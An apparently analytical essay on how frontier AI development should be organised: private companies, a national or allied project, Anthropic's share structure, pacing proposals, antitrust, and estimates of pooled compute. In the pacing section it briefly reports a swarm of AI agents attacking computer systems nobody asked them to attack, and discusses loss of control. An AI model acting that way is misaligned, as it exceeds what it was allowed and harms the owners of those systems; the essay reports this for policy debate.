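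A government's promise not to seize an extremely valuable company may not last, and Bostrom suggests several ways to strengthen it. Wealthy and powerful people would own shares and defend them. The company could put data centres and model weights abroad. It could also build data centres that run only while enough members of a group of foreign governments send coded approvals, so that several countries together could switch them off if Washington broke its word. Washington seems unlikely to agree to that last measure. According to Thierer, the Trump administration took direct stakes in a dozen companies within a year, and senior officials have reportedly held early talks with AI companies about buying shares or splitting profits.

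Bostrom makes a better case for private ownership than for having several developers. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or many. If there were only one, the government could waive competition law and license nobody else, which would remove the rivals that Hadshar and Davidson's argument depends on. He can see why someone might want a single company. Like a single national project, it could pause for safety work, and if it refused to build something harmful, no competitor would build it instead.

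He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly. He suggests putting government representatives inside the company or, at the extreme, forming a public-private partnership. Greater government involvement makes the company less able to act as a separate power.

### Favours and pressure

Thierer objects to almost any government control of AI. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing deals. He argues that under state control, political decisions would replace experiment, companies would compete for officials' favour instead of for customers, and America would give up the private investment that put it ahead. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms.

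Much of this is about lost progress rather than danger, and someone who fears loss of control might be glad if officials slowed that progress. Thierer's points about favouritism and free speech are more relevant to the seizure of power. If officials had a say in how a model answers political questions, they could penalise opinions they disliked. With only one model at the frontier, users would have no equally good alternative.

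His best example is the Trump administration's special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, which it used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. So a government may not need to own most of a company to overrule a particular decision. A similar stake in an AI developer might give officials a veto over a release or over who gets access.

Thierer's other examples are less helpful to the case for private ownership, because the companies in them were privately owned. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to set routes and prices for American airlines, and Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to fix it, decided that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that it had to be abolished. Thierer also accuses the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission of threatening broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage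 of the Iran war. Officials got their leverage from regulation and licensing, and they could get the same leverage over five competing AI companies.

Thierer would accept that, since he opposes AI licensing too and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Hadshar and Davidson can't respond the same way, because they count on regulation to limit racing. One of their suggestions, requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model, would give whoever controlled that body a veto over every developer.

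### Checks inside a single project

A carefully designed national project might avoid some of these problems. Hadshar and Davidson describe one limited to initial training and safety testing. It would then have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could stop the project from making money, buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. It could also limit the project's ties to the government and require it to publish its assessments of what its AI can do and how risky it is.

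Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules requiring a national project to sell access would last, because the rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals without any official having to act, but a rule works only while someone is willing and able to enforce it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its restrictions once it had enormous power. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to an answer, though they allow that someone may yet produce one.

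Competition is a more durable safeguard than an internal rule, though it also depends on policy. A government that allows five companies today can merge them next year, perhaps after a war scare. But it would have to do so openly, against the wishes of rich owners and subject to challenge in court. Managers of a secret project could drop an inconvenient rule without the public hearing of it.

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single state project with several private developers, and think the gap between a good and a bad version of either is much bigger than the gap between the two arrangements. They also think that if one would go well, the other probably would too, because both depend heavily on the US government doing its job well. A government too weak or too partisan to restrain its own project would probably also regulate several companies badly.

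### Who controls a private developer

A private company can be controlled by a few people. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and had to set out who would control the company afterwards. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
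| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". However, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the votes of the Class A holders.

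The founders' control depends little on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Together they therefore own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. They lose that vote only after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the founders' company.

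The trust is the main counterweight. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their power to choose most of the board has no end date. The head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist fill four of the trust's five seats. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the trust described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also thinks the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them, but that it would end up running Anthropic once enough founders had left.

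The trustees also don't run the company day to day. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they choose directors and give advice, while managers decide how to build and release models. The online commentator loops (2026) adds in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust isn't public. Loops also reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October. The trust's appointees therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, a founder, had the power to break ties.

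Seven founders and four trustees would therefore normally choose every director of Anthropic, one of the largest frontier developers. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a national project's funding. Anthropic's customers and outside shareholders have no comparable power, although regulators and courts do. Anthropic's arrangement is less unusual than it sounds. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, and Bostrom acknowledges that a few people hold controlling stakes in Meta and in Google's parent, Alphabet.

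People around the world may be able to buy a share of Anthropic's profits, but they won't get a real say in what it builds. This weakens Bostrom's argument more than Hadshar and Davidson's, because his Gini comparison is about money much more than influence. His model allows for founders' shares with a thousand votes each, although he would ideally like votes to be spread widely. Keeping control narrow may make AI safer, since founders who can't be outvoted are free to delay a profitable model, but they are also free to release a dangerous one.

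Hadshar and Davidson's argument requires the people in charge of different companies to be independent and willing to expose one another, but it doesn't require each company to be democratic. Links between companies could undermine this independence. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also holds non-voting shares in Anthropic and owns many of the chips Anthropic uses. The shares give Google no formal say in Anthropic's decisions, but Anthropic might still hesitate to accuse a company whose data centres it can't do without.

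## The case that common rules matter more than ownership

A single national project could slow down without having to persuade competitors to do the same. A rule that applied to every developer could also slow them all down, while leaving the chips, models and engineers with several companies. People who prefer such a rule think the main danger is that AI will improve faster than anyone can make it safe. They think a government project could go too fast as easily as a company could.

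Common rules are meant to deal with the danger that each company's models pose to everyone else. A company that delays a model on its own loses sales, and a rival's model may cause a catastrophe anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among American developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, although none of them could go first without losing ground to rivals.

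### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the Institute for Progress's count, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

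Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and said companies should start slowing down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The swarm did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar one could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

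Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and the White House later endorsed similar steps in an accord.

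*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Amodei doesn't use "pacing" to mean a halt, which he still considers infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei's rivals quickly supported him. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea.

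In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish banks. An evaluator from a non-profit can report a broken promise, but somebody else has to act on it.

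### Whether companies would slow down by themselves

Companies might hold back without any law if they feared a disaster enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this with a model of two companies that care only about profit. Each can develop AI at any speed from zero to some maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

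The companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe speed. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do, so talks between them could affect which one occurs. Hiding new models makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is a good argument for Amodei's evaluators, even if they can't punish anyone.

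Two evenly matched companies earn more at the safe speed than by racing forever only if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is the growth rate of their profits when both race. The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by slowing down. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept to the safe speed. Racing would then pay better if the risk were below about 5% a year.

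A risk of 4% a year adds up to about one in three over ten years. The companies in the model would accept it because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Real executives may care about more than profit, and nobody knows the true risk. Still, the model shows why a government might need to impose a limit even if companies fully understood the danger.

### What a binding rule could look like

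The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *Plan A*, has made the most concrete proposals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with simple rules and moving to better ones that are harder to administer. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training.

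A milder rule could, for example, reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety work. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so this rule would have cut the compute it could use for private research by roughly nine-tenths. Alternatively, the government could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

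Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, using safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Outside assessors would examine each company's case and estimate its risk, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, below 1% a month. Each company could choose how to stay under the cap. It might use a safer algorithm that needed ten times as much compute, and it could move faster when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

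In a worked example with three companies, Lifland and colleagues estimate that such a regime would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both numbers are their judgments, and a 40% risk would still be terrible.

Even if each company's risk is capped, more companies mean more total risk, because independent risks add up. At 1% a month, one developer would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and five would have a 45% chance between them. To keep the total as low as it would be with one project, the government would have to cap the combined risk and divide it among the companies, giving each of the five about 0.2% a month, and they would probably fight over their shares.

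The regime also works only if assessors can estimate the risk. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. He says assessors would therefore have to make judgments with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval. He also objects that blocking unsafe releases would not protect ideas from theft before a release.

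An auditor with good access can measure how much compute a company devotes to customers much more reliably than the chance that its next model will kill everyone. That is a strong argument for beginning with limits on compute. But a compute limit would slow a careful company as much as a careless one, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

Some people would wait before imposing either kind of limit. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that AI is progressing rapidly towards automating AI research, but says it is less clear how dangerous this would be. It proposes defining danger thresholds first, and giving companies incentives to reallocate their resources if AI crosses one.

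### Antitrust law

A slowdown that companies arrange among themselves may be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like one. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quotes him asking the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

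On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for it. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the four plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's reply. These statements may not be enough to win, because chief executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to act on it. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep their clients from discussing development speeds and dates with rivals.

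In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. For example, ProMarket explains that a company can ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

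If the government set the limit itself, much of this problem would go away, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. The lawsuit is therefore a more serious obstacle to voluntary pacing than to a legal cap.

### Sharing a project with allies

Other proposals combine common rules with a project that several governments share. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. It would start with a pilot training run. If that went well, the partnership would gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it.

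Belfield compares this partnership with private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks the national project first on security, and private companies first on feasibility because they already exist. These rankings are one researcher's judgment. He expects Washington to make the final decisions, though allies could object or leave. He also admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

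The philosopher William MacAskill gives allies more formal power in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but presents his design as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Under his draft treaty, any other run above 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's approval.

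The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need at least five of the other eight founders to pass one. Half the data centres would be abroad, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no government could take the model for itself.

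Both designs would end in pooling. They would remove most of the competing developers that Hadshar and Davidson rely on and use allied governments as the main check instead. A foreign government with a working switch could stop an American president, which a rival company couldn't do. But it might be less likely than a rival company to notice a hidden flaw in the model, unless it had its own experts inside the project.

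MacAskill's project would also speed up AI development at first, by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts this in return for a lead big enough to let the project stop when it needs to. People who want to slow AI development down now are unlikely to accept that trade.

### Rivals abroad

Mandatory testing in the U.S. wouldn't bind Chinese companies. In August, David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, raised this objection and warned that such testing would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). He also considers AI too powerful to centralise, so he would presumably like a national project even less.

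Lifland and colleagues answer that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A slowdown would leave them with less advanced models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. How much this helps depends on how heavily they rely on American work. Suppose American companies were nine months ahead and dropped to half speed. Chinese companies would catch up in eighteen months if they kept going at full speed, or in three years if the American slowdown cut them to three-quarters speed. The rule could provide useful time in either case, but eventually China would have to agree to it or America would lose its lead.

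Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking that agreement. Washington and Beijing have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI. MacAskill would use trade to press countries outside his project to stop frontier training. Those that agreed would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits, and those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China might well decide that its own frontier models were worth more than this deal.

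### How much power a rule needs

A rule that can stop a dangerous training run gives the state a lot of power over AI companies, because someone has to know what their chips are doing and be able to shut the run down. Belfield's version of domestic regulation could eventually include official approval before each frontier run, usage reports from large data centres, inspections, and a ban on accumulating advanced chips for companies that break the rules.

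*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act, the law Ackerman would use, might also allow a national project. But a regulator would have only a veto, while the project's leaders could also decide what to build.

A weaker rule is less open to abuse but may not achieve much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluators couldn't block the release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore do little to slow developers down.

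Among the stronger rules, those that leave officials less discretion seem safer. If the law sets the same compute shares for everyone, it is fairly easy to see when an official treats one company differently. But an official who has to estimate existential risk could judge a critic's company too dangerous and a friend's safe, and outsiders would struggle to prove bias. Lifland and colleagues concede that their preferred regime is more vulnerable than the simpler ones to a malicious or incompetent government.

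Letting private bodies do the checking could limit the state's power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing organisations to certify developers. Certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The organisations could also pass safety information between rival developers, which would reduce the antitrust problem. But companies would join voluntarily, so a developer that cared more about speed than legal protection could stay out.

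## Does pooling produce larger training runs sooner?

Pooling, unlike a common rule for all companies, would let one decision-maker order a training run that no single company would attempt. Supporters of a national project want this because it could put the country further ahead, and people who fear loss of control dislike it for much the same reason. Both sides assume that a pooled project would train bigger models than companies do and that bigger training runs make more capable models, but both assumptions seem less certain now than they did in 2025.

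### Epoch AI's calculation

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate. Berg and Ho imagine a project in which the US government combines private companies' compute and spends the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They don't recommend or predict such a project. They assume it has plenty of money and political support, and focus on the physical limits.

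The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use Apollo's share for three years and assume that 80% of the money buys hardware. Each dollar spent on H100 chips gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, and chips get 30% better value each year. The chips reach 40% of their rated speed, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. That gives

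0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 2 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho's second method starts from Nvidia's sales. The United States had about $99 billion of AI training hardware in mid-2025, after depreciation, and they project that it would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 it would have 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At 40% of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, the total is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, near their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

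A run of that size would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 400 times as large as Grok 4's, which at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the largest Epoch AI knows of. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If they continued to grow at that rate from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029. With fourfold growth, they would reach it in late 2029. A project that got there by the end of 2027 would be between one and two years early, though Berg and Ho say it would be about two years early.

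They get part of this acceleration from consolidation. Putting everyone's compute under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, even if no power station opened any sooner. The largest runs grow by about that much every year anyway, so consolidation alone would bring larger runs forward by about a year. The rest has to come from extra spending and from using nearly all of the chips for one run.

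### The same calculation with 2026 figures

Merging the leading developers would now increase the leader's compute by a smaller factor than before. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest frontier developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with 1.74 million, so merging all five would have multiplied the leader's compute by 3.5. If Google DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of its estimated range, the factor falls to 2.8.

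To turn a factor into time, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of yearly growth:

*t* = ln(*f*) / ln(*g*).

With *f* = 3.5, the merger makes larger training runs possible about nine months sooner if runs grow fivefold a year, and eleven months sooner if they grow fourfold. A government could go further and take every AI chip running in the country. If 72% of the world's 16 million running H100-equivalents were in the United States, the government would have about 11.5 million, or 6.6 times OpenAI's fleet, and would gain 14 to 16 months. But it would have to take chips from cloud customers, video recommendations and advertising as well as from chatbots.

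The gain from pooling will shrink further if the leading company's share of compute grows. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leader to be using up to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. If its share reached 40%, pooling all the world's AI chips would multiply its compute by only 2.5.

The extra spending has mostly happened without a national project. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or around 2% of GDP, on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is well over twice the Apollo program's share. In 2025, Berg and Ho noted that American companies were already on course to spend roughly $244 billion a year.

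The chips have also arrived early. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the United States probably passed 27 million H100-equivalents some time in 2026, at least a year before Berg and Ho's date. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

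A government could still add $244 billion a year to what companies spend. That would raise total spending by about a third, but the number of chips bought might rise by less. Epoch AI found in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026, mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. Government purchases would push prices up again unless chip factories could produce more.

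The table shows the largest training run each fleet could complete in 100 days if it were used for nothing else and ran at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 24 |
| Five frontier developers merged, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 84 |
| All AI chips running in the US, end of 2025 | 11.5 million | 7.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 160 |
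| Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 370 |

The first row shows that OpenAI could have repeated the largest known training run in about four days. Companies keep some run sizes secret, so there may have been larger runs, but a shortage of chips clearly isn't the only thing limiting their size. Companies also want chips to serve customers and do experiments, and they don't seem to think one enormous run is the best use of them.

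The leaders of a national project might choose differently because they wouldn't need revenue. They could take the chips that serve customers, which were about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but around a billion people would then lose access to ChatGPT. Even without those chips, merging the developers would make a larger run possible, though the project's leaders would still have to prioritize it over experiments.

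### One run across many sites

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They consider this achievable on a single site. Power companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act.

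The 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho include the 40% utilisation in their power estimate, which seems to assume that a chip working at 40% of its rated speed draws 40% of its full power. Real chips draw much more than that. Without the discount, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts. Other sources also imply more than 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100-equivalents. Dean forecast 550 watts for each H100-equivalent in 2027, which comes to 15 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 gigawatts for 15 million, which scales to more than 18 for 27 million. Epoch AI's documentation gives 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025, and at that rate the project would need almost 29 gigawatts.

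No single site is likely to have that much power soon. Existing chips have power, but they are scattered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A pooled project would therefore have to build a giant new campus or train one model across many distant data centres.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a single training run could be spread across many sites. The plan would place a data centre beside each of 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would link the data centres, which would have 10 gigawatts of power in total.

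In data parallelism, every site keeps its own copy of the model. Each site processes part of a batch of training data and calculates how the weights should change to improve the model's predictions. The sites then exchange and combine their results, and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next batch.

The sites have to exchange the changes quickly, or the chips will sit idle. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion weights, trained on batches of 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of words). Finishing in 100 days means about 1.8 million updates, or roughly one every five seconds. If each exchange takes no more than a quarter of a second, the exchanges add at most five days to the run. The obstacle is the amount of data, not the distance, since light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times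 the capacity of one of the big transatlantic cables.

The fibre and switches to link the data centres would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres themselves. Together, the data centres would support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times Grok 4's. Nobody has done this at anything like that scale, but Nvidia has tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings close to each other.

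A real merger would be more complicated than the plan. Epoch AI assumes identical Nvidia servers, whereas pooled American compute would include Google's and Amazon's own chips, which need different software. More links between sites also mean more that can fail, and permits for fibre across many states could take a long time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, is easier to split between sites than the first stage of training, so a project might assign that work to the less well-connected sites.

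Spreading the run across 23 sites with data parallelism also puts a complete copy of the weights at each site, so guards would have to protect every site. This weakens the argument that a national project would give thieves only one target.

### What could use up the head start

Nine to eleven months isn't long, and a project could easily lose some of it. Berg and Ho point out that developers normally work up to a much bigger run with a series of smaller ones, to find out what breaks. The smaller runs have to happen in order, so more chips help only a little. They think this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and needed far more human effort.

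War is another difficulty, because a government is most likely to seize compute when it expects to fight. If the war is over Taiwan, most of the supply of new chips could stop. Dean estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of its part of the market. The government could still pool the chips already in the country, and the shortage might make it keener to do so, but it would gain only from consolidating them.

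Delays from the merger itself are harder to estimate. Five companies with different chips, software and habits would have to become one organisation, while their lawyers argued about contracts and officials decided which researchers could have security clearances. If this delayed frontier work by six months, it would erase more than half of the gain. A government that took only the companies' chips and left their teams in place might lose less time, but the five teams would then compete for the pooled chips.

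A merger could also reduce the variety of research, because a project with one research director and one enormous run to prepare will probably back fewer ideas than five independent laboratories would. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued important algorithmic advances and found that researchers could have made half of them with only eight H100 chips. A shortage of compute can even help research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how researchers with limited compute found cleverer ways to use it, which led to surprisingly good models from companies such as China's DeepSeek.

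The five laboratories waste a lot of effort rediscovering what the others have already found and kept secret. A merged project could combine their best methods immediately, which might well matter more than combining their chips.

### Whether a bigger run is a more dangerous one

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. On 4 December he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's run and a two-thousandth of Berg and Ho's. About 15,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, could complete a run of that size in 100 days.

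So training a dangerous model may not require a pooled project, or even a very big company. Pooling the chips of the five largest developers would still leave many others with 15,000 chips, and any of them who also had Anthropic's methods could train a similar model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the online commentator backslashN (2026) sees this as very bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large data centres. *Plan A* would make AI research public on the theory that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use it dangerously. If small clusters are enough, keeping the research secret would be safer.

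Run size may still matter. Kaplan's figure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the largest, such as Mythos, may have taken more. The total for a final run also leaves out the experiments that made it possible. Kaplan himself thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A project that jumped to 10²⁹ FLOP could find that methods that had looked useless were very powerful, and it would have had no way to discover this on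 a smaller run.

The size of a training run is still a poor guide to a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores on an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 isn't small, but small differences don't mean much because the companies measure prediction on different data and the test conditions varied.

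The same problem shows up in more recent models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's models have improved at prediction about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that improvement on measures of what the models can do hasn't sped up to match. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

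If compute matters mainly through research, the greatest danger from pooling may be faster research rather than an enormous training run. Dean forecasts that a leading company in late 2027 will use about 20% of its compute for training runs and 35% for experiments. He also expects it to use 6% to run a million copies of a superhuman AI researcher. This part of the forecast depends on a scenario of very fast progress, and he says it is much more speculative than his chip counts. But it shows how a project with 3.5 times as much compute could use it for more than training a bigger model. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks progress might speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A limit on the size of training runs would do little to prevent that speedup.

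### A sudden jump or a longer lead

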